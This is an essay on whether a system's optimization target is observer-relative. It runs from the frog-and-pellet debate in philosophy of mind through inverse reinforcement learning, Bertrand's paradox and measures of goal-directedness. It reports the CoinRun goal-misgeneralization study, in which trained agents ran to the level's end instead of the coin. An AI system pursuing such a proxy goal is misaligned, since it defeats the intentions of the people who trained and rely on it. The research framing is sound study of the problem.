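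The score depends on whether we take the frog's target to be food or small dark moving things. Suppose that a random flick of the tongue would catch a small dark moving thing once in 64 tries, and that all such things in the pond are food. A frog that catches one scores 6 bits on either target. Now suppose that half of them are pellets. A frog that catches a pellet still scores 6 bits if its target is small dark moving things, but 0 if its target is food. A frog that catches a fly scores 6 bits if its target is small dark moving things and 7 if its target is food.

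### What the frog's eye is for

Philosophers usually discuss the frog as a puzzle about representation. When something small and dark moves past, the frog's eye sends a signal to its brain, and philosophers ask what this signal represents. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the signal represents food, but not if it represents small dark moving things.

On the simplest theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. This leaves no room for error. If someone mistakes a piece of crumpled paper for a cat, the paper has caused a thought of a cat, so by this theory the thought was about "cats or crumpled paper" and was correct. This is called the disjunction problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of it in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. In the frog's case, the unwanted disjunction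 is "fly or pellet".

One way to choose between the descriptions is to ask what the signal evolved to do. Eating flies, not pellets, helped the frog's ancestors survive. Fodor replied that if flies and small dark moving things always occurred together in the ancestral pond, snapping at either was equally useful. The frog's evolutionary history would then be the same under both descriptions.

Defenders of the evolutionary approach answer that a trait is selected *for* an effect only if that effect helped to cause its selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so pumping is the heart's function. This answers Fodor's general point well, but it doesn't settle the case of the frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that frogs got fed *by* detecting small dark moving things. Both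 the detecting and the feeding helped to cause the trait's selection, and neither is a side effect like the thumping.

Fred Dretske, who based his theory of representation on information, met a similar problem in certain ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them pull them toward magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen mud where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The tiny magnets have then given a false indication if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but a correct one if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

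Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new signs of the same thing, then no fixed list of signs can replace the thing itself as what the animal detects. Barry Loewer objected that the learning stops when the animal dies, so the list is finite. The requirement also seems to rule out innate perception, and Dretske later relaxed it. The idea is still useful for optimization, because if a system finds a new route to the same end each time an old sign fails, we have good reason to think that its target is the end, not any of the signs. The bacteria can't do this, because they have only the magnets.

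Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both appeal to evolutionary function, but they disagree about what the frog's signal represents. Millikan looks at the prey-catching system, which uses the signal. That system exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. She concludes that the signal represents frog food and that the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Neander looks instead at the visual system, which produces the signal. It has never been able to respond to nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for doing so. She concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. On her view the pellet is not a mistake, but a frog with a damaged thalamus does make one when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

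Critics of Millikan point out that a successful snap required more than food. The fly also had to be free of infection, and no crow could be nearby. The signal would then seem to represent "uninfected food with no crow about", which is absurd. According to the revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of signaling such things only if something that reaches the eye carried information about them, and nothing does. This answer is reasonable, but it brings her closer to Neander because it relies on what the eye can detect.

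Fodor's own solution makes no use of evolution. He thought that frogs respond to pellets only because they respond to flies, and not the other way round, and that the signal is therefore about flies. But it is hard to tell which response depends on the other when the frog's eye treats flies and pellets alike.

Artiga notes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that none of these proposals has won general agreement. Artiga also rejects the idea that the signal represents everything at once, a small, dark, nutritious, unpoisoned thing, because no scientist describes animals in this way. Dennett accepts that there may be no single right answer for a frog, and David Papineau says the same of animals whose beliefs and desires are not distinct. Millikan resists this conclusion. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she grants that it is often unclear what natural selection selected for, but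 calls such unclarity "local, not holistic". That seems right about the frog. Its target may be food or small dark moving things, but it isn't sinking to the bottom of the pond, even if eating enough lead would cause that.

### Pulling the candidates apart

The pellet is an example of a perturbation test, in which we change a system or its surroundings to see which target it still reaches. The procedure is simple:

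1. List the candidate targets that fit everything observed so far.
2. Find a situation in which they favour different outcomes.
3. Put the system in that situation and discard any candidate that it misses although it could have reached it.
4. Repeat the test on the candidates that remain.

The condition at the end of step 3 is the difficult part. A frog that swallows a pellet has missed food, but perhaps it couldn't tell the pellet from a fly. Suppose a fly is worth 1 to the frog and each flick of the tongue subtracts 0.1. A frog that is after food and can't tell the difference should snap whenever the chance of a fly is above 10%. If half of the passing objects are pellets, it should snap at all of them, just like a frog that is after small dark moving things. The two frogs should behave differently only if more than 90% of the objects are pellets and the frog that is after food has had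 a chance to find this out. If a frog then stopped snapping, that would be evidence that it was after food. If it kept snapping, it might be after small dark moving things, or after food but unable to learn.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the test has a clear result but does not settle the argument. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this habit keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski replies that these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

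Millikan accepts that her theory has this consequence. But the disagreement is less serious for optimization than for representation, because we can describe two processes with different targets. The mechanism in each kimu steers toward red, as the flag shows. Natural selection steered the population toward survival by means of the taste for red. The frog may be similar. Its eye and tongue steer toward small dark moving things, while the process that shaped them steered toward well-fed frogs.

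### Which changes to a reward make no difference

Inverse reinforcement learning gives the perturbation test a mathematical form. The observer assumes that the agent knows its surroundings and chooses well, which removes the difficulty about the frog's eyesight, and tries to infer only what reward the agent pursues. The agent maximizes its total reward over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

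Some changes to the reward never alter which behaviour is best:

- **Adding the same number to the reward in every state.** If the process goes on forever, every policy's total rises by the same amount.
- **Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.** This stretches the scale without reordering the totals.
- **Potential shaping.** Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The agent in effect receives Φ on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole history the additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no choice can affect.

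Shaping can produce a goal that looks quite different from the original. Suppose a walker at a junction can pick an apple at once, or go through a gate and pick a pear one step later. Either fruit ends the walk. Reward X gives 2 for the apple and 3 for the pear, and nothing for the gate. Reward Y gives 2 for the apple and 2.7 for reaching the gate, and nothing for the pear. With γ = 0.9, the pear is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from the junction, so both rewards make the gate route worth 2.7, which beats the apple. Y is X after potential shaping, with Φ = 3 at the gate and 0 elsewhere. Someone watching this walker will see the same route under either reward, so they can't tell whether the walker wants to reach the pear or the gate.

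A change in the situation separates the two.

| Situation | Gate route under X | Gate route under Y | Apple | Choice under X | Choice under Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, γ = 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2 | gate | gate |
| Less patient walker, γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2 | apple | gate |
| Pears out of reach beyond the gate, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 2 | apple | gate |

A single set of choices reflects both what the agent gets now and what it expects later, without separating the two. Changing the discount rate or the consequences of an action affects only what the agent expects later.

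Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much this helps. Their agent isn't perfectly consistent. It takes better actions more often, but takes every action sometimes, with probabilities that depend on how much better one action is than another. The observer knows all these probabilities, written π(a|s) for action a in state s, and also knows a number λ that measures how random the agent is. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v whatever, which assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward fits the observed behaviour and gives the states those values:

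f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that may follow)

The behaviour does not restrict v. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a reward consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only 3 of them are independent, or 30 across all the states. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state.

If the observer also sees an agent with the same reward in a second environment, or with a different discount rate, there are 40 equations for 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that this normally determines the reward, except for a constant added everywhere. But if the agent's actions never affect which state comes next, for instance, changing the discount rate never helps. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of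 shaping. The second environment fails to identify the reward if some shaping in the first environment and some shaping in the second would change the reward in the same way.

The result also depends on what information the reward can use. Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action. If it can also depend on where the action leads, we can define a reward Z, which is like Y except that it subtracts 0.3 for every step that begins and ends at the gate. When the pears are out of reach, a walker who goes through the gate is stuck there, and the discounted penalties add up to 2.7, which cancels the reward for arriving. The walker under Z therefore takes the apple, as under X, so blocking the way to the pears no longer distinguishes Z from X, although changing the discount rate still does.

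In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the observer designs the tests, adding a known reward to the person's own unknown reward in each task and watching what the person does. Suppose someone can stay in a state for a reward between −1 and 1 or leave for a state with zero reward, and the true reward for staying is 0.3.

- With no added payment the person stays, so the reward is at least 0.
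- With a charge of 0.5 the person leaves, so it is at most 0.5.
- With a charge of 0.25 the person stays, so it is at least 0.25.

Each test halves the interval, and after ten tests it is about 0.002 wide. Every state can have its own charge in the same task, so more states don't require more tasks.

Amin and colleagues also prove that two reward functions that depend only on the state lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. Even doubling the reward can change the best behaviour, because the person would then give up twice as much of the known payment to get the same thing. They regard the leftover constant as a matter of notation. This is a good answer to part of the worry about observers, because an observer has to choose a zero point for the reward, but the choice doesn't affect any prediction and is no more troubling than the choice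 between Celsius and Kelvin.

Both results rely on an assumption about how well the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann pair a reward of the opposite sign with a planner that reverses it again. This pair makes the right prediction in every environment, so no series of tests can rule it out. Amin and colleagues note that if the task never changes, the reward stays unidentified, but the observer hardly needs it because copying the person's behaviour is enough. The difference between targets that coincide under current conditions matters only for predicting what will happen when those conditions change.

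### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known perturbation test on an artificial system uses a simple video game, CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which brings a reward of 10. Nothing else is rewarded. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so the goals "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" coincided throughout 100,000 different levels and 200 million steps of play.

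Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more ordinary failure in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions does nothing sensible. Training had always rewarded the agent for getting the coin, so the reward used to train a system doesn't by itself determine the system's target. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin.

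The first test didn't show whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. That supports "move right" as the target. But the network also contains a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and across 950 images a coin made no noticeable difference to them. An observer who looked only at the critic would have named the wall as the target. The moves are better evidence of where the agent is steering, because the critic doesn't choose them, but looking inside a system can suggest a second target instead of confirming the first.

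Other tests in the same study separated other pairs of goals. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Keys had been scarce in training, so "collect keys" had worked nearly as well as "open chests".

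To check that such behaviour is goal-directed, the researchers applied the method of Orseau and colleagues to simulated paths on a grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, wherever the goal now was, had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 7% for paths from a simulated policy that could follow only one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The method can thus detect that a system has a target even when it is not the one the designer intended.

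Later reruns confirmed the main result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. A coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect many coins without aiming at any. Another agent in the same study kept learning in the test levels, without any information about rewards, and went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

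### What the tests leave open

No finite number of tests can rule out every rival target. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall fits both "move right" and "move right until 2040 and left after that". If a target is just a yes or no for each situation, and 20 situations remain untested, then 2²⁰ targets, more than a million, fit all the tests so far.

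Artiga classes "mosquito or pellet" with grue, and thinks it unfair to expect a theory of representation to solve a problem that affects all reasoning from evidence. The same applies to optimization. If grue-like rivals made the agent's target observer-relative, they would make the colour of emeralds observer-relative too. We could exclude the rivals because they take longer to state, but that depends on choosing a language in which "green" is simpler than "grue", and the choice of language was already a problem for description length.

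This is consistent with the theorem that two environments are enough to identify a reward, because the theorem assumes a fixed list of states and a reward that stays the same across environments. But if the state includes the date, like the clock reading that allowed whole histories to be targets again, no observation of a coin in 2039 tells us the reward for a coin in 2041. The tests therefore identify a reward relative to a state space, which somebody has to choose first.

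In some situations, there may also be no fact about what the target includes. Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, imagines two frogs with identical nervous systems, one of which lived before pellets existed. Given its nervous system, that frog would have snapped at a pellet if it had met one, but this doesn't establish whether pellets were part of its target. Allen argues that if a signal could represent things that merely might have existed, we could never know what any signal represents, because nobody could list all those things. He prefers to ask about the inedible objects that frogs have always met, which raise the same question without imaginary examples.

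A trained network that has stopped learning usually has a definite response to any situation we could put it in, but in a new one its behaviour may no longer have a target. An agent that gets stuck in a corner of an unfamiliar level, for example, isn't aiming at the corner. If a system is still learning, its response to a new situation may depend on what happens to it first, so two equally fair ways of introducing a frog to pellets might lead to different habits.

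We must also decide which perturbations count. The frog with the damaged thalamus snaps at hands, but we don't conclude that frogs are after hands, because we treat the damaged frog as a different system. Adding randomly placed coins to 2% of the training levels also produces a different system, so we learn from it how targets arise rather than what the original agent's target was. A pellet changes only the surroundings, but we still have to decide whether an object that frogs never met in their evolution is a fair test or a trick. Allen thinks that such choices depend on what we want to explain. For example, researchers translate the alarm calls of monkeys and chickens as "avian predator present", and leave out that the animals call only when others who could benefit are nearby.

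Once we have chosen a test, the result doesn't depend on us. The agent either stops at the permeable wall or goes through it. But coextensive targets agree in all the conditions that shaped the system, such as the ancestral pond or the training levels, so we can't avoid choosing a test by admitting only those conditions. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. A test that distinguishes the targets therefore has to go beyond those levels, and neither the game nor the agent determines how far.

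## The cube factory: what would have happened without optimization

Even when everyone agrees on a system's target, its score in bits depends on the baseline. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and its owner wants them as small as possible. A new machine makes a cube with half-metre sides. To score the machine, we need the probability that a cube would have been at least this small without optimization. We know nothing about unoptimized cubes, so it seems reasonable to treat all possible sizes as equally likely.

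But "size" could mean the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. A side of at most 1/2 is the same as a face of at most 1/4 and a volume of at most 1/8.

| Quantity with a uniform baseline | Probability of a cube at least this small | Bits if small is better | Bits if large is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Face area | 1/4 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Volume | 1/8 | 3 | 0.19 |

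The machine and the cube are the same in every row. The volume baseline gives the highest score if the owner wants small cubes and the lowest if the owner wants large ones, so we can't call one baseline generous and another strict.

Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of baseline. A second machine that delivers a side of 1/4 scores 2, 4 or 6 bits, so it beats the first machine in every row. With a fixed target, no baseline can give a better outcome a lower score than a worse one, because fewer outcomes are at least as good as the better one. But we can't say how strongly either machine optimizes, or compare it with a chess program, without settling on a baseline.

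### The principle of indifference

We applied the principle of indifference to the cubes, which means giving possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, uses a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres to show how this rule contradicts itself. The chance that an edge is at most 1 centimetre comes out as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, as it does here.

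The rule has had some successes. In the eighteenth century Buffon asked how often a needle would cross a line if someone dropped it on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If every distance from the nearest line and every angle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%, and people who have tried it got results very close to that. But we could describe the needle by how far one end reaches toward the line instead of by its angle, and van Fraassen shows that a uniform distribution over that quantity gives 25%.

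The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known contradictions in 1889. In one, a straw falls at random across a circle and marks out a chord. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle?

- If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform between zero and the radius, the answer is 1/2, because the chord is long enough whenever that distance is less than half the radius.
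- If the chord's ends are uniform around the circumference, the answer is 1/3, because the second end has to land in the third of the circumference farthest from the first.
- If the chord's midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to land in an inner circle with half the radius.

Somebody who was trying to throw long chords, and managed one of exactly this length, would therefore score 1, 1.58 or 2 bits.

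Most writers have replied that the problem is badly posed, since nobody has said what "at random" means. Van Fraassen thinks this reply gives up the principle of indifference altogether. The principle was meant to supply probabilities when information is missing, and if somebody has to tell us which quantity is uniformly distributed, we no longer need it. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, says that the principle gives equal probabilities to alternatives that are similar in a certain respect, and that the tricky part is to say which respect.

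### Jaynes and the unskilled thrower

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argues that Bertrand's problem has exactly one answer. The problem leaves the circle's size and exact position unspecified. If there is a definite answer, it can't depend on either, so the same distribution of chords must hold for a slightly larger circle or one slightly to the left.

This requirement eliminates two of the three answers. If the ends of the chords were uniform around one circle, they wouldn't be uniform around a smaller circle inside it. Uniform midpoints would stay uniform if the circle changed size, but not if it shifted to one side. Only the uniform distance from the center stays uniform under both changes, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then stood over a 5-inch circle and tossed broom straws onto it. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction.

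Jaynes has a good explanation of why ignorance can predict how straws fall. Any rain of straws that departs from the predicted distribution must produce different distributions on different circles, and a thrower who can barely hit the circle doesn't have enough control to treat neighbouring circles differently. So the predicted distribution is the one that takes the least skill to produce. This is very close to what a measure of optimization needs from its baseline, and it comes from facts about clumsy throwing rather than anyone's preference for one description.

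The answer still depends on how the straws are thrown. Jaynes accepts that a precise enough machine could toss them to give any distribution of chords. Drory (2015) goes further and argues that the symmetries themselves don't give a unique answer, because we can implement them in several ways, depending on the process we imagine producing the chords, and each of the three classical answers satisfies them under some process. So there is a baseline for straws that a clumsy person tosses from above, but not for random chords in general.

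We can also use symmetry to choose a baseline for the cubes. If the unit of length is irrelevant, the baseline should stay the same when we multiply every length by a constant. The only distribution with this property is the log-uniform one, which gives every doubling of size the same probability. Van Fraassen works this out for cubes with sides between 1 and 3. The chance of a side below 2 is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, and we get the same answer for a face below 4 or a volume below 8.

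This works only if the range excludes zero, since there are infinitely many halvings between 1 and 0. If the smallest possible cube has a side of 25 centimetres, the machine's half-metre cube scores 1 bit. If the smallest possible side is 1 centimetre, the score is 0.24 bits, and if it is 1 millimetre, 0.15 bits. As the minimum approaches zero, so does the score. The result therefore depends on the smallest cube that anyone thinks possible, which may be one that nobody would ever make.

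Other cases are worse. A glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of water and wine, with at least 1 of each, and we want the probability that at least half of it is water. The philosopher Peter Milne pointed out that a log-uniform distribution over the proportion of water gives 0.27, while a log-uniform distribution over the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. A bartender who wanted as much water as possible and got exactly half would score 1.9 bits under the first distribution and 1 bit under the second. Jaynes conceded that his method leaves this problem ambiguous.

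### Maximum entropy and its base measure

Jaynes also advocated a more general rule, the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the distributions that fit what we know, it selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly. If we have a finite list of outcomes and no other information, this is the uniform distribution, so the result still depends on what we put on the list.

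For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum, and its value depends on which variable we integrate over. We can compare two baselines for the cubes. We use natural logarithms, so entropy is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Baseline | Entropy over side | Entropy over volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform in side | 0 | −0.90 |
| Uniform in volume | −0.43 | 0 |

Whether we integrate over side or volume, the baseline that is uniform in that variable has the higher entropy. So when we use the maximum entropy principle to choose between the two baselines, the result depends on the variable we started with.

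The standard fix is to measure entropy relative to a base measure m, as −∫ p log(p/m), which has the same value whichever variable we use. But when we have no further information, the distribution that maximizes it is m itself. Anyone who chooses a uniform distribution over volume as the base measure will therefore get that distribution back as the answer. Extra information, such as the average volume of the cubes, would move the answer away from m, but it would still depend on m.

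### Counting outcomes, doing nothing and acting at random

People who measure optimization have therefore looked for baselines in the situation itself. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that reviews several measures, starts with Yudkowsky's count of outcomes and then replaces it with a "default distribution". This distribution may represent what we expect if the agent doesn't act, if it takes some default action, or before it acts.

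Counting outcomes is the simplest baseline, and it assumes that the outcomes on the list deserve equal weight. That assumption fails in an example from a commenter on the post, where the first outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold and all the others are different ways of breaking them. With 1,023 ways of breaking them, anything that prefers the laws to hold scores 10 bits while doing nothing. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes the general point that Bertrand's paradox can arise even with a finite list of outcomes, because the list may not be the right one for the principle of indifference.

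A baseline of doing nothing avoids this. In an example from the discussion under the post, a robot tidies a room that someone thought had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, so the robot scores 11 bits. These bits don't come from uncertainty about the robot, and the score would be higher if the person were even surer that the room would have stayed untidy.

As with the blind tosses of the marble, we could replace these beliefs with a measured frequency by setting up the messy room several times, sometimes with the robot and sometimes without. But a thousand rooms that stay untidy can only show that the probability of a room becoming tidy is probably not much above one in a thousand, so an experiment of that size can't support scores far above 10 bits. The rooms also have to differ, or they would all turn out alike, and somebody has to decide how they differ. For example, the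 result could depend on whether the experiment includes houses where a grandmother sometimes drops in and tidies up.

"Doing nothing" also isn't always well defined. If we switch off the cube machine, there is no cube, and we can't use a ranking of cubes by size to decide whether that is better than a cube with a side of half a metre. We could compare the machine with a default action instead, such as the factory's old setting. But if the old setting always gave a side of 0.8 metres, the probability of a side of at most half a metre is zero, so the new machine scores infinitely many bits, and so would a machine that gave a side of 0.79 metres.

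Comparing the world with and without the system gives Filan's bottle cap a high score and gives an optimizer with a competent backup no credit. The alignment researcher Abram Demski has also objected that if the baseline consists of somebody's beliefs, it must leave out what they know about the agent.

Another proposal is to compare the agent with one that picks its actions at random. This gives the agent credit only for its choices, not for what its surroundings would do anyway. It assumes that we can list the possible actions and that random ones are a fair comparison, which they often aren't. An aircraft in steady level flight stays up if the pilot leaves the controls alone, but moving them at random would probably crash it. A pilot who sits still therefore scores zero when compared with doing nothing, but very high when compared with acting at random.

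Counting outcomes can give a very different answer from counting actions. One commenter imagines two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world by your standards and one that produces a taco. If we count possible worlds, pressing the first button takes far more optimization than pressing the second. If we count actions, choosing the right button is worth 1 bit in either case. Here, counting actions seems to be a better measure of what the agent did, while counting worlds seems to be a better measure of how unusual the result is.

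A simplicity-weighted baseline gives more probability to behaviour with a shorter description. Kosoy's measure uses one for policies, and so does the "device" half of the calculation by Orseau and colleagues. This removes the need to treat all items on a list equally, but the result again depends on the choice of language. It can also be odd when simple things are good. Suppose we weight cubes by how simple their sides are to write down, with a probability of 1/2 for a side of 1, 1/4 for a side of 1/2, and 1/4 for all smaller sides combined. A machine that delivers exactly 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one that delivers slightly less scores 2, only because 1/2 is short to write down.

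The same commenter thinks that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline that represents this correctly already contains most of what we wanted to learn from the measure. That seems right about the taco, but it's too pessimistic about the robot, because we can find out how often rooms tidy themselves without a theory of optimization.

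### A mouse and two directions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines and tests maximum entropy goal-directedness, the most carefully developed measure with a random-action baseline. In the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, a system scores highly for a goal if assuming that it pursues that goal predicts its actions much better than assuming that it chooses them at random.

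Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

1. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and how well it does. For the mouse, these behaviours all have the form

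   P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

   where β measures how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably.
2. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and work out the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves.
3. Subtract the same average for a prediction of random moves.

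If a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, because the formula then gives exactly 80%. The average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random moves it is log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1. The average logarithm is then 0, and the mouse scores 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit.

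Now suppose the mouse's nervous system has two motor commands for going right, with identical effects, and still only one for going left. The mouse's path doesn't change, but a random choice now has three options, so its average logarithm is log(1/3) = −1.10. When the cheese is on the left, the method still predicts the perfect mouse's command with certainty, which gives log(1) = 0. When it's on the right, both commands for going right are equally good and the method splits the probability evenly between them, which gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The average of 0 and −0.69 is −0.35, so the perfect mouse scores −0.35 + 1.10 = 0.75 nats.

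| What the mouse does | Score with two commands | Score with three commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The extra command changes the score because it changes what a blind mouse would do. The blind mouse picks commands at random, so it now goes right two thirds of the time, finding cheese on the left less often and cheese on the right more often. With 100 commands for going right, the perfect mouse would score 2.31 nats, and its score would grow without limit as we added more. If we also split "left" into 100 commands, the score returns to 0.69, so only uneven splitting distorts it.

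We could count commands as one when their effects are identical, but it's less clear what to do if one command makes the mouse walk and another makes it leap. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change if we record decisions or outcomes in finer detail.

The rock is a harder case for this baseline. If a rock can only stay where it is, random choice predicts its behaviour perfectly and it scores zero. But if an observer lists five options, staying or moving one step north, south, east or west, and assigns the rock the goal of being at this spot, it scores log 5 = 1.61 nats for every step it stays there. The measure requires a list of what the system could have done, and for a rock the four moves are imaginary.

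The observer's choice of scale doesn't affect the score, which stays the same if we double every utility or add a constant to all of them. A simpler version, which fixes β at 1, lacks this advantage, because it rates the mouse as more goal-directed if we assign the cheese a utility of +2 instead of +1. A system also scores zero for any goal that it can't influence. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is no accident, but they note that one could make these scores negative.

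### Measuring goals on a cliff

The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. On 30% of moves, wind blows the agent one square farther up than its chosen move would take it, so the safe route stays some distance from the cliff.

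In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four. They scored the best policy for each version for the actual reward. They then used a small neural network to search for the reward over squares that best predicted the policy, and scored the policy for that reward too.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best reward found |
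| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls sharply at first. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. This doesn't explain the score's slight rise at the end. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at those squares, a narrower and harder goal than the one it was given. In the first row, the actual reward predicts better than the reward the network found. This can happen because the search may miss the best reward, so its result is only a lower bound.

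In another experiment, the agent made a random move some fraction of the time. With 10% random moves, the score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 2.4, and with 70% it was almost zero. Such a large drop at 10% is probably partly because the method assumes that a goal-directed agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to take it toward the cliff as anywhere else. The best reward the network could find still scored 26.1. So the measure also relies on an assumption about how agents make mistakes, and an agent that makes them differently can get a low score for its own goal.

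MacDermott and colleagues list several other limitations. Calculating the score requires running various policies in the environment, so watching the system isn't enough. The calculation may be impractical for large systems. The score also depends on where the system spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

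The choice of variables matters most to whether optimization is observer-relative. If we allow goals about a system's own actions, the triviality objection returns, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the squares of the grid. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. The score may also be misleadingly low if a system is aiming at something we didn't think to include. They therefore treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

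### Drawing goals at random

MacDermott and colleagues use a random choice of action as their baseline. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a random choice of policy, and compare it with a random choice of goal. In what they call uniform reward sampling, they give each state or each transition between states a random reward between −1 and 1, then take a policy that is optimal for those rewards. A policy's score is

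G = P(policy | random rewards) / P(policy | random choice of policy)

A policy scores above 1 if it is optimal for many reward functions and below 1 if it is optimal for few. Calculating the score doesn't require guessing which goal the system has.

With two commands, the mouse has four possible rules: go to the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. A random choice gives each rule a probability of 1/4. If we assign random rewards to the two outcomes, cheese and no cheese, then half the time cheese has the higher reward and the mouse should approach it, and half the time the mouse should avoid it. The approach and avoid rules therefore each score (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, or 1 bit, and the other two score zero.

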